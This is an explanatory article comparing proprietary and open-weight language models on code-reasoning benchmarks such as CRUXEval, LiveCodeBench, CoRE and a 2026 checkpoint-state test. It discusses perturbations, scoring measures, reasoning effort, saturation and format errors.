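# Frontier and open-weight language models on the same code-reasoning tests

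## What do code-reasoning tests ask, and which models are compared?

Code-reasoning tests measure how well a language model can work out what a program does without running it. The model receives a short program, usually with one input, and must state what the program would return. Researchers use these tests to compare models that companies keep on their own servers, such as GPT, Gemini and Claude, with models that anyone can download, such as Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek. They also make small, controlled changes to the test items to see whether a model that solved the original still solves the altered version.

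Orvalho and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?*, illustrate their work with a Python function much like this one, which adds up the even numbers in a list:

```python
def f(nums):
    total = 0
    for n in nums:
        if n % 2 == 0:
            total += n
        else:
            total += 0
    return total
```

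For the input `[5, 2, 8, 3]`, `total` starts at 0 and the loop goes through the numbers in order. The expression `n % 2` gives the remainder after dividing `n` by 2. For 5 the remainder is 1, so the condition fails and the `else` branch adds 0. For 2 the remainder is 0, so `total` becomes 2. The 8 is also even and brings `total` to 10. The 3 is odd and adds nothing, so the function returns 10.

### Four changes to one item

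A controlled change to a test item is a perturbation. Here are four, each made to the original function and input.

| Change | What happens to the item | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Renamed variable | `total` becomes `uoWIfiQc` throughout | 10 |
| Swapped if-else | The condition becomes `not n % 2 == 0` and the two branches trade places | 10 |
| Changed operator | `==` becomes `!=` | 8 |
| New input | The function stays as it was; the list is now `[5, 2, 8, 6]` | 16 |

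Renaming the variable and swapping the branches are meaning-preserving changes, which leave the output the same for every input. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska use three more. They mirror a comparison, so `n % 2 == 0` becomes `0 == n % 2`; they turn the `for` loop into a `while` loop with an explicit counter; and they unroll the loop, stopping it one pass early and running the last pass in a copy of its body after the loop. Other test makers insert code that never runs, or a comment that misdescribes the function.

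Their formal definition of equivalence requires a rewritten program to give the expected output only on each input in a fixed test suite, not on every possible input. A small suite could therefore let in programs that aren't equivalent. For example, replacing the condition with `n in (2, 8)` still gives 10 for `[5, 2, 8, 3]`, but the function now ignores a 4. The five rewrites avoid this problem because each follows a general rule about how Python works.

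Turning `==` into `!=` is a meaning-changing mutation, a small edit that makes the program produce a different output on at least some inputs. The function now adds the odd numbers, 5 and 3. The edit doesn't change the output for every list. In `[3, 1, 4]`, for example, the even numbers and the odd numbers both add up to 4. Test builders therefore have to run the edited program and keep only the items whose output changed.

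Tests can also change the rules of the language while keeping the program and input the same. If the instructions say that `==` means "is not equal to", the right answer becomes 8.

These kinds of change test different things, so a score that mixes them is easy to misread. Repeating the same answer is a good sign only when the change leaves the correct answer the same. A model that has memorised the answer 10 for this function and always repeats it would get the renamed and swapped versions right, but the changed operator and the new input wrong. A model that traces the code but is confused by odd variable names would fail only the renamed version.

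### Predicting outputs and inputs

In output prediction, a model gets a program and an input and must state the exact output without running the code. In input prediction, it gets the program and an output and must state an input that produces that output. *CRUXEval* (Gu, Rozière and colleagues, 2024) uses the same short Python functions for both tasks. LiveCodeBench, the other test set that recurs in this literature, has an output-prediction task built on programming-contest problems.

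Infinitely many inputs make the function above return 10, including `[10]`, `[2, 8]` and `[4, 6, 1]`, so a checker with one stored answer would mark most correct answers wrong. Gu and colleagues instead run the function on the model's input and accept the answer if it returns the required output. They check both predicted inputs and predicted outputs with a Python assertion, a statement that raises an error when its condition is false. Models therefore don't lose marks for writing the same value differently. For example, Python treats two dictionaries with the same entries in a different order as equal. A model could complete `f([5, 2, 8, 3]) == ` with `f([5, 2, 8, 3])`, which is true but doesn't show that it can predict the output, so a careful checker rejects answers that call the function.

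Orvalho and Kwiatkowska say they chose output prediction because it is easy to check automatically and because success at it is closely tied to understanding what code does.

Writing code is a separate skill from reasoning about it. In HumanEval, a code-writing benchmark, the model writes a function from an English description, and the function is run against test cases. A model can often do this by reproducing a familiar pattern, without tracing any particular execution from start to finish. Gu and colleagues built their benchmark because code-writing tests largely didn't measure the ability to trace execution.

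A coding agent is a model that works in a loop with tools and may run code, so it could answer the question about `f` by calling the function and reading the result, 10. Researchers who test code reasoning deliberately withhold the interpreter. Gu and colleagues concede that nobody should expect a language model to replace an interpreter on complicated programs, but they consider following a few simple steps a basic requirement. Running the code is also not always possible, for example when a code review covers a fragment whose surrounding system is missing. Still, these tests don't measure how good an agent a model would make.

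### How much the model may write first

In direct prompting, the researcher asks for only the answer, so the model must produce "10" immediately, doing any calculation inside the network. With chain of thought, the model first writes out its working, much like the trace above, and can read back each intermediate value of `total` before it continues. The same model can score quite differently on the same item in the two modes.

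Reasoning models blur this division. Their developers have trained them to reason at length before they answer, often with an adjustable setting, called reasoning effort, for how much they do. Alibaba's Qwen4-35B-A3B, for example, has four levels of effort and an off switch, according to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest public model, apparently has no off switch. TrustList's software directory entry *GPT-6.2 Astra* reports that OpenAI's interface rejects requests that set the effort to "none". If that is right, researchers can run the Qwen model without prior reasoning but not Astra, and a results table that listed both under "direct prompting" would be comparing two different conditions.

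### Scores and drops

The usual score is pass@1, the average share of items a model answers correctly in a single attempt. Models choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get a right answer one time and a wrong one the next. Researchers therefore draw several answers per item and average the results. Gu and colleagues drew 100 per item from each downloadable model and 10 from each GPT model. If a model is right in 7 of 10 attempts on one item and 3 of 10 on another, its pass@1 across the two items is 50%. The more lenient pass@5 counts an item as solved if at least one of five attempts succeeds.

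Researchers measure the effect of a perturbation by comparing accuracy on the original items, *a*, with accuracy on the altered ones, *b*. The absolute drop is *a* − *b*, in percentage points. The relative drop is (*a* − *b*) / *a*, the loss as a share of the original accuracy. A model that falls from 90% to 72% has an absolute drop of 18 points and a relative drop of 20%.

Models can rank differently depending on whether the drop is measured in percentage points or as a share of original accuracy. If a second model falls from 50% to 36%, it loses 14 points, fewer than the first model, but 28% of its original accuracy, which is more. Calling either model "more fragile" therefore requires naming the measure, and a "drop of 20%" is ambiguous because it could refer to either one.

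### Proprietary, open-weight and frontier

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that its developer sets by training. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, a lecture at Harvard, defines open weights as trained weights that anyone may download and run. A proprietary model can be used only through its owner's service. Open source is stricter than open weights because it also requires the training data and code. Many papers on code reasoning write "open-source" when they mean open-weight, but Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of the sixteen notable open releases it examined came with the information about training data that the standard definition of open source requires. So even with a downloadable model, outsiders mostly cannot check whether the test items were in its training data.

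"Frontier" describes a model's capability at a given date, not how it can be accessed. Most frontier models are proprietary. Mozilla reports that on 1 September 2026, closed models held the top four places on one widely used index and open models held the next four. The cut-off for the frontier is a matter of choice, and a generous one includes several open-weight models.

The labels also don't sort developers into two groups, because some developers offer both kinds of model. Google sells access to Gemini and gives away the weights of Gemma. OpenAI, known for its closed GPT models, published the open-weight gpt-oss in 2025. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) reports that Alibaba did not release the weights of its new flagship, Qwen4-Max, unlike those of earlier Qwen flagships. Less than three weeks after that launch, in December 2026, Alibaba released the weights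 of Qwen4-35B-A3B. Readers therefore can no longer tell from the name "Qwen" alone whether a model is open.

Open-weight models vary widely in size. Qwen4-35B-A3B has 35 billion parameters, of which it uses about 3 billion at a time. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has 552 billion, and Mistral Large 4, which Mistral announced in October 2026 as an open-weight model, has a trillion. A study that compares the newest GPT with an open-weight model small enough for a laptop varies both size and access, so its result cannot be attributed to access alone.

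Nine model families appear repeatedly in the comparisons. A family is the series of models that one developer has released under one name. As of early December 2026, the families are as follows.

- GPT (OpenAI) is proprietary apart from gpt-oss. The newest members, Astra for the hardest projects and Sol for everyday work, appear in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.
- Gemini (Google) is proprietary, and its newest member is Gemini 4 Neon, from November 2026.
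- Claude (Anthropic) is proprietary. Claude Fable 5.2 led the publicly available models on 3 December, by the index that Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used.
- Qwen (Alibaba) is now mixed, with Qwen4-Max closed and Qwen4-35B-A3B open.
- Llama (Meta) is open-weight and has reached Llama 4; Meta's newer downloadable model, Muse Spark Open, has a different family name.
- Gemma (Google) is open-weight, and Lambert gives Gemma 4 as the current generation.
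- DeepSeek (the company of the same name) is open-weight. The release list of DeepSeek (2026) has V4.1-Flash-1017, from October, as the latest model. The weights of the September version are free for commercial use, as Franzen (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*, notes.
- Codestral (Mistral) is a family of models for code. The newest on record is Codestral 25.08, from August 2025, which ChangeRadar's *Mistral* places in the company's commercial "Premier" tier. The Codestral that counts as open-weight is the 2024 model, whose weights Mistral published and whose hosted version it has since retired.
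- GLM (Zhipu) is open-weight. Its latest major release in Lambert's timeline is GLM-5.3, from August 2026.

### Why the comparison matters

These comparisons can help, for example, a hospital or a bank that cannot send its code to an outside service. It needs to know how much accuracy it would lose by running a downloadable model on its own machines, and whether that model stays accurate on code unlike the textbook examples.

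The other use is to judge how far open-weight models trail closed ones. Raschka measures this in days, by finding the date when a public proprietary model first reached an open-weight model's score on a general capability index. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. The index covers many abilities, so the lag in code reasoning could be longer or shorter.

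Developers have begun to base decisions on this gap. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes a policy document of 3 December in which DeepSeek committed to comparing each new model with the strongest open-weight model and with leading closed ones before publishing its weights. *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (观察者网, 2026) sets out the policy's three levels. A model below the best existing open-weight model may be released after routine evaluation. One that matches or beats that model but stays short of the frontier needs a further risk analysis. One that reaches the frontier in a risk area such as cyberattacks stays closed unless that analysis shows a sufficient margin of safety. 观察者网 noticed on 4 December that the document had disappeared from DeepSeek's website, so it is unclear whether the policy still applies. DeepSeek's comparison covers dangerous capabilities and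 does not use code-reasoning scores. But any such rule depends on measuring the gap correctly, and unequal reasoning settings or leaked test items could put a model on the wrong level.

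## How large is the gap on unmodified programs?

The gap on short Python functions was wide in 2023 and is now much narrower. In the first CRUXEval comparison, GPT-4 led Meta's open-weight Code Llama by 36 percentage points on output prediction when both models wrote out their reasoning. Two years later, an open-weight model slightly smaller than that Code Llama scored 12 points above GPT-4's old result. The size of the lead has always depended on how much the models could write before answering, and at least partly on what their developers trained them on.

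### The first measurement

Gu and colleagues used the 34-billion-parameter Code Llama model to write their test programs. They gave it the name of a built-in Python method for strings, lists or dictionaries, and asked for a function that used the method, plus five test inputs. This yielded about 102,000 functions across 69 methods. They then ran the functions on their inputs to get the correct outputs.

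They wanted problems that a good programmer could solve in about a minute without taking notes, so they kept only functions of 75 to 300 characters that finished within two seconds, always returned the same result, and avoided floating-point numbers and awkward arithmetic. They then drew 800 of these at random, each 3 to 13 lines long.

With 800 items, a model's score varies by about 1.5 points depending on which functions are in the test, so a lead of a point or two means little. Smaller samples are noisier. *From Brewing to Resolution* (2026), a study of how models process code internally, includes direct-prompting scores on 200 of the 800 items. A DeepSeek-Coder model with about 7 billion parameters scores 45.5% on those 200, whereas Gu and colleagues measured about 40% for a model of that family and size on the full set.

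With chain of thought, GPT-4 scored 74.8% on input prediction and 81.9% on output prediction (the abstract gives the output figure as 81%), while Code Llama 34B scored 50% and 46%. Gu and colleagues presented this as a gap between open and closed models, but their numbers support a narrower claim, that GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model, including its predecessor, GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 was also proprietary, yet with direct prompting it scored 49.2% on input prediction against 47.4% for the open-weight DeepSeek Coder 33B, a difference close to the noise.

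GPT-4 was still unreliable on simple code. On 54 of the 800 output-prediction items, it failed all ten attempts, even with chain of thought. One function checks whether the string `uMeGndkGh` ends in `kG`, and GPT-4 wrongly answered that it does.

### Written working widened the gap

The code-execution part of *LiveCodeBench* repeats the comparison on code that people wrote. Jain, Han and colleagues (2024) started with about 2,000 correct solutions that users submitted to LeetCode, a programming-contest site. They removed programs with heavy arithmetic or very long executions and kept at most six solutions per problem, which left 479 items from 85 problems. These functions are more complex than CRUXEval's.

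The table shows the best proprietary and the best open-weight output-prediction score on each test, with and without chain of thought.

| Test | Mode | Best proprietary | Best open-weight | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRUXEval | Direct | GPT-4, 63.4% | DeepSeek Coder 33B, 44.0% | 19.4 |
| CRUXEval | Chain of thought | GPT-4, 81.9% | Code Llama 34B, 46.0% | 35.9 |
| LiveCodeBench | Direct | GPT-4 Turbo, 45.9% | Codestral, 37.9% | 8.0 |
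| LiveCodeBench | Chain of thought | GPT-4o, 91.0% | Llama 3 70B, 55.5% | 35.5 |

On both tests the gap is much larger when the models are allowed to write out their reasoning. Doing so raised GPT-4o's LiveCodeBench score by 52 points and DeepSeek Coder 33B's by 5, but lowered Code Llama 34B's by 4. Most of the early lead therefore came from how much the best proprietary models gained by working through a program step by step. When they had to answer at once, they were only moderately better than the best open-weight models. The CRUXEval gap with chain of thought may be somewhat overstated, because Gu and colleagues ran it on only two open-weight models, both Code Llama.

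Scores from direct prompting can also be poor measures of reasoning ability. Claude 3 Haiku, a small proprietary model, scored 0.7% on LiveCodeBench with direct prompting and 28.3% with chain of thought. The direct score is so close to zero that the model probably didn't put its answers in the required form, so the score is weak evidence of whether it could work them out.

### Other languages and real repositories

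Python dominates the training data of most code models, so the gap might differ in other languages. In *CRUXEval-X*, Xu, Cao and colleagues (2024) translated CRUXEval into 18 more languages, including C++, Java, Racket and Shell. They had GPT and DeepSeek models write the translations, ran each one against translated tests, and returned any errors to the models for repair. The final benchmark has 500 problems in each language. The translating models were also among those tested, but the researchers found that models did not do significantly better on code they had generated themselves.

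The comparison covered 24 models, using each model's single most likely answer. GPT-4o averaged about 74% on output prediction across the 19 languages, and the open-weight DeepSeek-Coder-V2, with 236 billion parameters, averaged 65%. GPT-4o's lead was 8.6 points in Python and ranged from 5.6 points in Java to 12.8 in Shell. With 500 items per language, chance alone could produce most of that spread, so there is little sign that the gap depends on the language. Proprietary models did not always score higher than open-weight ones, as DeepSeek-Coder-V2 beat the proprietary GPT-4o mini on output prediction in all 19 languages.

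Real software is a harder test than short functions in any language. For *CodeSense*, Roy, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected 744 projects in Python, C and Java, ran the projects' tests and recorded the values of variables during each run. They used these records to make about 4,500 questions, some about the output of a whole function and others about the result of a single statement or the number of times a loop runs.

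None of the 14 models exceeded 50% on single Python statements. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, consistently the best of them, got only about 20% on blocks of three Python statements and under 10% on similar blocks in C. Models had the most trouble with arithmetic and calls to library functions, and adding the library definitions to the prompt helped little.

The open-weight models did significantly worse than the proprietary ones as blocks grew longer, but this doesn't show that realistic code widens the gap between them. The open-weight models in the study had at most about 14 billion parameters, so their disadvantage could come entirely from size. Low scores also limit how large the gap can be. If the best model gets 20%, no other model can trail it by more than 20 points. The benchmark's code is also more realistic than its inputs. *Evaluating LLMs Code Reasoning Under Real-World Context* (2026) notes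 that the benchmark leaves out inputs with more complex types, such as the custom objects that real programs pass around.

### How open-weight scores rose

The early gains came from better small models. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) reports that a 15-billion-parameter model clearly beat Code Llama 34B on CRUXEval output prediction and came close to DeepSeek Coder 33B. Later that year, Alibaba's *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* (2024) gave scores of 56.5% and 56.0% on the two CRUXEval tasks with chain of thought. By mid-2025, according to *Seed-Coder* (2025), open-weight models with 7 and 8 billion parameters were ahead of DeepSeek Coder 33B, again with chain of thought.

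The Qwen and Seed-Coder teams both reverse the two tasks in their descriptions, calling output prediction "CRUXEval-I" and input prediction "CRUXEval-O". Anyone comparing their scores should check which task each one belongs to. The mix-up hardly matters for Qwen, whose two scores are half a point apart.

Scores have risen much less with direct prompting, at least among small models. Code Llama 7B scored 36.4% on output prediction in 2023. The newer Llama 3.1 8B scored 37.8% in *What I cannot execute, I do not understand* (2025), a study of training on program execution.

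The highest open-weight scores come from Code World Model (CWM), a 32-billion-parameter model that Meta released for research in September 2025. *CWM* (Meta FAIR CodeGen Team, 2025) reports the model's results on CRUXEval output prediction in several modes and lists other open-weight models alongside it.

| Model | Mode | Output prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | Reasoning mode off | 60.0% |
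| Llama 4 Scout | Reasoning mode off | 61.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Reasoning mode off | 67.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | Reasoning mode off | 72.5% |
| CWM | Reasoning mode off | 83.4% |
| CWM | Direct | 66.6% |
| CWM | Full reasoning | 94.3% |

Turning off the reasoning mode evidently differs from direct prompting, since CWM scored 83.4% with the mode off and 66.6% with direct prompting. The two tests also sampled answers differently, but that is unlikely to explain a 17-point gap. The models could probably still write some brief working with the reasoning mode off. If so, Qwen3-32B's 72.5% and GPT-4's 63.4% from 2023 don't show that Qwen is better at answering immediately.

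Reasoning raised CWM's score by nearly 28 points over direct prompting. Llama 3 70B gained almost as much from chain of thought on LiveCodeBench in 2024, but reached only 55.5%. CWM's reasoning averaged 1,164 tokens (word fragments) per answer. When CWM instead wrote a compact line-by-line trace of the program, it used only 497 tokens and scored 87.7%.

Comparable scores for the open-weight models of 2026 are harder to find. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) points out that researchers still test execution reasoning less often than code writing.

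### What training on execution traces changed

Part of CWM's advantage came from unusual training data. Language models mostly learn from the text of programs, which seldom shows what happens when they run. Meta's researchers ran more than 120 million Python functions and recorded the local variables after each line. For the earlier function that adds up even numbers, such a trace would show `total` going from 0 to 2 to 10. The model learned to predict these traces from the code.

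To measure the effect, the CWM researchers trained several smaller models with 8 billion parameters. All had the same initial training on 6 trillion tokens, followed by a further trillion from different mixtures of data. The model trained on a mixture with GitHub pull requests (proposed code changes) but no traces scored 44.6% on CRUXEval output prediction. Adding the traces raised this to 73.9%, while input prediction rose only from 45.8% to 51.5%. These scores are from before any reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to reason at length.

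They also briefly fine-tuned the models and tested them on SWE-bench Verified, where a model works as an agent to fix real bugs in open-source projects. The score barely changed, from 18.6% to 18.4%. Data recorded from software agents at work raised it to 22.1%, but added less than a point to the output prediction score.

The 29-point gain on output prediction is larger than the gap between GPT-4 and the best open-weight model under direct prompting in 2023. The model's size and the amount of training stayed the same, so the choice of training data alone can produce a large difference on CRUXEval. A model trained on traces can therefore score much higher on this test without being any better at repairing software.

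Fine-tuning also raised open-weight models' scores in other experiments. Gu and colleagues fine-tuned Code Llama 34B on nearly 140,000 functions like those in their benchmark, and it matched GPT-4's direct scores on both tasks. But half of the training examples used functions from the benchmark with different inputs, and accuracy still levelled off below 70%. In *What I cannot execute, I do not understand*, fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on program outputs raised its direct score from 37.8% to 49.3%, and models trained on full traces scored much higher still when they could predict several steps in turn.

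Training for code writing can likewise leave execution reasoning unchanged. WizardCoder 34B is Code Llama 34B fine-tuned on data derived from OpenAI's models. It scored 73.2% on the code-writing test HumanEval, against 53.7% for Code Llama 34B, but on CRUXEval output prediction with direct prompting the two models scored 41.2% and 41.1%. This is a good reason to measure the two skills separately, as *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* also concludes from the CWM results.

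None of this proves that training data caused the actual gap between proprietary and open-weight models. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't tell whether their models learned from execution traces. The experiments do show that the gap on short functions is a poor guide to how much two models differ in general.

### Saturation

CRUXEval-style output prediction is saturated, meaning the strongest models get almost every item right. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro score about 99% on unmodified programs. On 800 items, a model at 99% makes eight mistakes and one at 98.5% makes twelve. That difference is too small to say which model is better, especially if some of the remaining items are odd rather than hard.

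High scores can also make differences look small. If one model scores 99% and another 94%, the gap is five points, but the weaker model makes six times as many mistakes. Suppose a longer program had ten parts, each as hard as one CRUXEval function, and a mistake in any part made the answer wrong. The stronger model would then get about 90% of such programs right and the weaker one about 54%. This assumes that mistakes in different parts are independent, which is probably not quite true, and real programs are difficult in ways that short functions aren't. Still, a five-point gap on easy items could mean a gap of more than 35 points on longer programs, or almost no gap if the weaker model's mistakes come mostly from a few unusual features, such as an obscure string method, that longer programs rarely use.

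Gu and colleagues expected models to improve and suggested reusing their recipe to make harder tests by having a model generate many programs, running them to get the answers, and loosening the filters. Researchers can also ask about much longer executions, as a benchmark from October 2026 does.

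## Does the gap widen when programs run longer or intermediate values are asked for?

The gap widens on the October 2026 benchmark, which tests the same programs on short inputs, on long inputs and at points partway through a run. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the open-weight DeepSeek-V4-Pro were 1.5 points apart on short runs and 23.7 points apart when they had to give the values of several variables after a long loop. Most of the widening came from asking for the variables, and less from the extra length. CoRE, a benchmark of shorter functions, shows almost no gap on intermediate values, so the widening probably depends on how much a model has to keep track of.

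### One loop, four questions

*Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* contains 400 cases from 371 Python and C++ programs. Each case has a program with a loop, a short input and a long input. One of them comes from a programming contest. Shortened, and with clearer variable names, its main loop looks like this:

```python
zeros = ones = total = 0
for ch in S:
    if ch == "0":
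        zeros, ones = 1, zeros + ones
    else:
        zeros, ones = ones, zeros + 1
    total += ones
print(total)
```

The program takes a string of 0s and 1s and counts the substrings that come out as 1 when their characters are combined from left to right with NAND. NAND gives 0 only when both of its inputs are 1. At each character, `zeros` and `ones` hold the number of substrings ending there that come out as 0 and as 1. For the input `00110`, the variables change as follows.

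| Character | `zeros` | `ones` | `total` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 9 |

The program prints 9, which answers the first question. The second question runs the same code on a string of 1,002 characters, `01` repeated 501 times, and the program prints 251,502. A model can find this without going through 1,002 steps, because the first `01` adds 2 to the total, the second 4, the third 6, and so on. After *n* pairs the total is *n*(*n* + 1), and 501 × 502 = 251,502.

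The other two questions also use the long input, but ask for variables instead of the printed result. One asks for their values inside the loop, after 501 characters, when `total` is 63,250 and `ones` is 500. The other asks for them just after the loop, when `total` is 251,502 and `ones` is 2. In the original program, both answers also include a third variable, which repeats the value of `ones`. Here the question about the state after the loop has to be at least as hard as the one about the final output, because its answer includes the printed number and more.

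The researchers took 318 cases from the hard problems in LiveCodeBench and 22 from the very difficult ones in CodeContests, a collection of contest problems. Another 30 cases are textbook algorithms such as sorting and graph search. The last 30 run a single routine from NetworkX, a Python library for graphs, on different inputs. The researchers ran every program repeatedly to confirm that its output never varied and that the long input took more steps.

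They gave the four questions to four models in fresh sessions, without tools or code execution. GPT-5.6 Sol is proprietary, and anyone can download the other three. GLM-5.3's weights are available without an access check, under a custom licence, on the Hugging Face page *GLM-5.3* (2026). The DeepSeek model has 1.7 trillion parameters and takes up 893 gigabytes, according to Willison's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (on OpenRouter)* (2026). Qwen3.8-27B has 27 billion parameters and the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Alibaba says a compressed version runs on a laptop, according to eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits*. OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba have all released newer models since.

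### Where the gap opens

The table gives the percentage of correct answers with high reasoning effort. Each score covers 400 questions.

| Model | Short run, final output | Long run, final output | Variables inside the loop | Variables after the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.0 | 77.0 | 65.5 | 63.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 91.5 | 71.0 | 52.8 | 39.8 |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.2 | 64.5 | 36.2 | 33.2 |
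| Qwen3.8-27B | 82.0 | 44.2 | 16.5 | 14.5 |
| GPT's lead over DeepSeek | 1.5 | 6.0 | 12.7 | 23.7 |

Chance could easily produce a lead of 1.5 points on 400 questions, but not one of 23.7.

GPT's score fell 16 points on the longer input and DeepSeek's fell 20.5, so length alone widened the gap between them by only 4.5 points. Asking for the variables after the loop instead of the long run's final output widened the gap much more. It lowered GPT's score by a further 13.5 points and those of the three open-weight models by about 30 each.

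Part of the widening could be because the short runs were too easy to show the full difference between the models. Comparing error counts helps check this. On short runs, DeepSeek made 34 errors and GPT made 28, so DeepSeek made about a fifth more. After the loop, DeepSeek made 241 and GPT made 146, a difference of 65%. DeepSeek did fall further behind on the variables, and the easiness of the short runs doesn't fully explain the wider gap.

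The open-weight models also differ widely. DeepSeek beat Qwen by 25.3 points on the variables after the loop, a slightly larger margin than GPT's over DeepSeek. DeepSeek has about 60 times as many parameters as Qwen, which may explain much of the difference.

GPT's lead over DeepSeek also varied with the source of the programs. Across all four questions, GPT scored 80.7% and DeepSeek 65.9% on the Python problems from LiveCodeBench. DeepSeek was marginally ahead on the textbook algorithms, 83.3% to 82.5%, and both scored 81.8% on CodeContests. These last two groups are small, 30 and 22 cases, so they can't establish that the models are equal there, but they make it hard to treat the overall gap as a fixed difference between frontier and open-weight models. Complicated control flow doesn't seem to explain the variation, because the CodeContests programs branch much more than the Python ones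 from LiveCodeBench. Familiarity with the algorithms might, though the researchers didn't measure how much of the material was in any model's training data. GLM-5.3 trailed GPT by 20 points or more on both small groups.

### Reasoning made more difference than the choice of model

The researchers reran three of the models with reasoning switched off, or as close to off as the provider allows. The scores below combine all four questions.

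| Model | High reasoning | Reasoning off | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74.8 | 25.2 | 49.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 63.8 | 8.6 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 39.4 | 6.3 | 33.1 |

With high reasoning, GPT led DeepSeek by 11 points. Turning reasoning off lowered either model's score by about 50 points or more. DeepSeek with reasoning beat GPT without it by almost 39 points, and even Qwen, which fits on a laptop, beat GPT without reasoning by 14. Comparing a proprietary model at its lowest reasoning setting with an open-weight model at its highest would therefore reverse the ranking.

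On short runs, reasoning nearly closed the gap. GPT led DeepSeek by 27 points with reasoning off (46.2% to 19.2%) and by 1.5 points with it on. In early results on CRUXEval and LiveCodeBench, by contrast, the best proprietary models gained far more from writing out their reasoning than open-weight models did. Open-weight models have since learned to use long reasoning, and on short programs they now use it about as well as GPT does. The 27-point figure probably overstates the gap without reasoning, because GPT was set to "minimal" reasoning and may still have done some, while DeepSeek and Qwen had reasoning turned off.

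Without reasoning, hardly any model could report variables from a long run. GPT got 7.8% right inside the loop and 12.6% after it, DeepSeek got at most 0.5%, and Qwen got none.

### How far the benchmark can be trusted

The study's question types differ in several ways at once, so the researchers say the gaps they report don't isolate the effect of run length. A longer input can also send the program down different branches and produce bigger numbers and longer answers. The questions about variables add checkpoint code to the program, ask for several values together and require a structured reply.

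Their own statistics are a reason to doubt that length is the main difficulty. They paired the short and long questions for each Python program and model, which gave 1,372 pairs with high reasoning. The model got only the short input right in 339 pairs and only the long one right in 26, so the long inputs were clearly harder. But among questions of the same type, after adjusting for the model and the source of the program, doubling the run length raised the odds of an error by only about 5%, and the margin of error included no increase. One explanation is that models sometimes find a shortcut like *n*(*n* + 1), in which case the number of steps hardly matters.

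A small follow-up experiment suggests that finding the shortcut is only part of the problem. The researchers gave GPT-5.6 Sol a correct rule about each of 12 difficult programs, such as a formula for how a variable grows, without giving away the answer. Over three attempts per program, GPT got 26 of 36 answers right with the rule and 24 without it. When it also had to show its working, it got 24 right with or without the rule. In some wrong answers, it stated the rule correctly but then made an arithmetic error or miscopied a value.

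Answer format is a more awkward problem for the comparison between families. Models had to put their prediction inside a JSON object, a structured text format, and for the questions about variables the prediction was itself a JSON object. GPT broke the required format in 18 of its 1,600 high-reasoning replies, DeepSeek in 133, GLM in 396 and Qwen in 429. The graders still accepted a malformed reply when they could extract the right value, but they did so conservatively. If all 133 of DeepSeek's malformed replies had contained correct answers that the graders missed, its overall score would have risen by about 8 points, leaving it still behind GPT. The same assumption for GLM's 396 would erase its whole deficit of 19.5 points. This assumption is extreme, since the malformed replies surely include many wrong answers. But if the format errors fell mostly on the questions about variables, they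 could account for a good part of the wider gap on those questions.

The researchers list other limits.

- They kept one answer per question, so they can't say how much a model's score would change on a second attempt.
- "High" effort means something different at each provider, and they had no record of how many tokens each model used.
- The NetworkX cases were too hard to separate the models. GPT with high reasoning got 6 of 120 questions right, and every other setting got none.
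- Most programs come from contests, and the selection favoured explicit loops over, for example, recursion.

The work comes from the company Intent Computing. The three university researchers among its authors took part outside their university duties, and the paper declares no funding. No author lists an affiliation with any of the four model developers. The paper doesn't include the individual questions and replies, so outsiders can't use it to regrade the replies.

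### CoRE and the same problem written several ways

Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) also asked for intermediate values in *CoRE*, but with shorter functions and older models. They had seven language models write solutions to 1,044 problems from HumanEval and LiveCodeBench. They kept solutions that passed the tests, met a minimum level of branching and weren't too similar in text to other solutions to the same problem. After human experts reviewed these, 60 problems remained, with about four working solutions each (255 in total).

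They then ran the programs, recorded the variables at each step and had five models write 243 questions about them. A typical question is what value a variable has after the second pass through a loop. Experts checked these questions too.

Three of the eight models tested, DeepSeek-V3.2, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, have open weights. The table shows the results in percent. The two output columns and the last column show results with chain of thought. A model gets credit in the "every version" column only if it correctly predicts the output of every solution to a problem on every test input.

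| Model | Output, average over versions | Output, every version | Intermediate values, direct | Intermediate values, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96.8 | 87.9 | 19.0 | 64.9 |
| o3 (OpenAI) | 94.7 | 82.4 | 9.7 | 67.6 |
| Claude 4.5 | 88.5 | 68.1 | 62.4 | 64.2 |
| Claude 3.7 | 87.4 | 56.0 | 61.9 | 63.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 88.0 | 51.7 | 27.7 | 64.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 90.4 | 64.8 | 68.0 | 64.8 |
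| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.2 | 34.1 | 62.9 | 63.3 |
| Qwen-3 | 78.1 | 12.1 | 9.4 | 18.9 |

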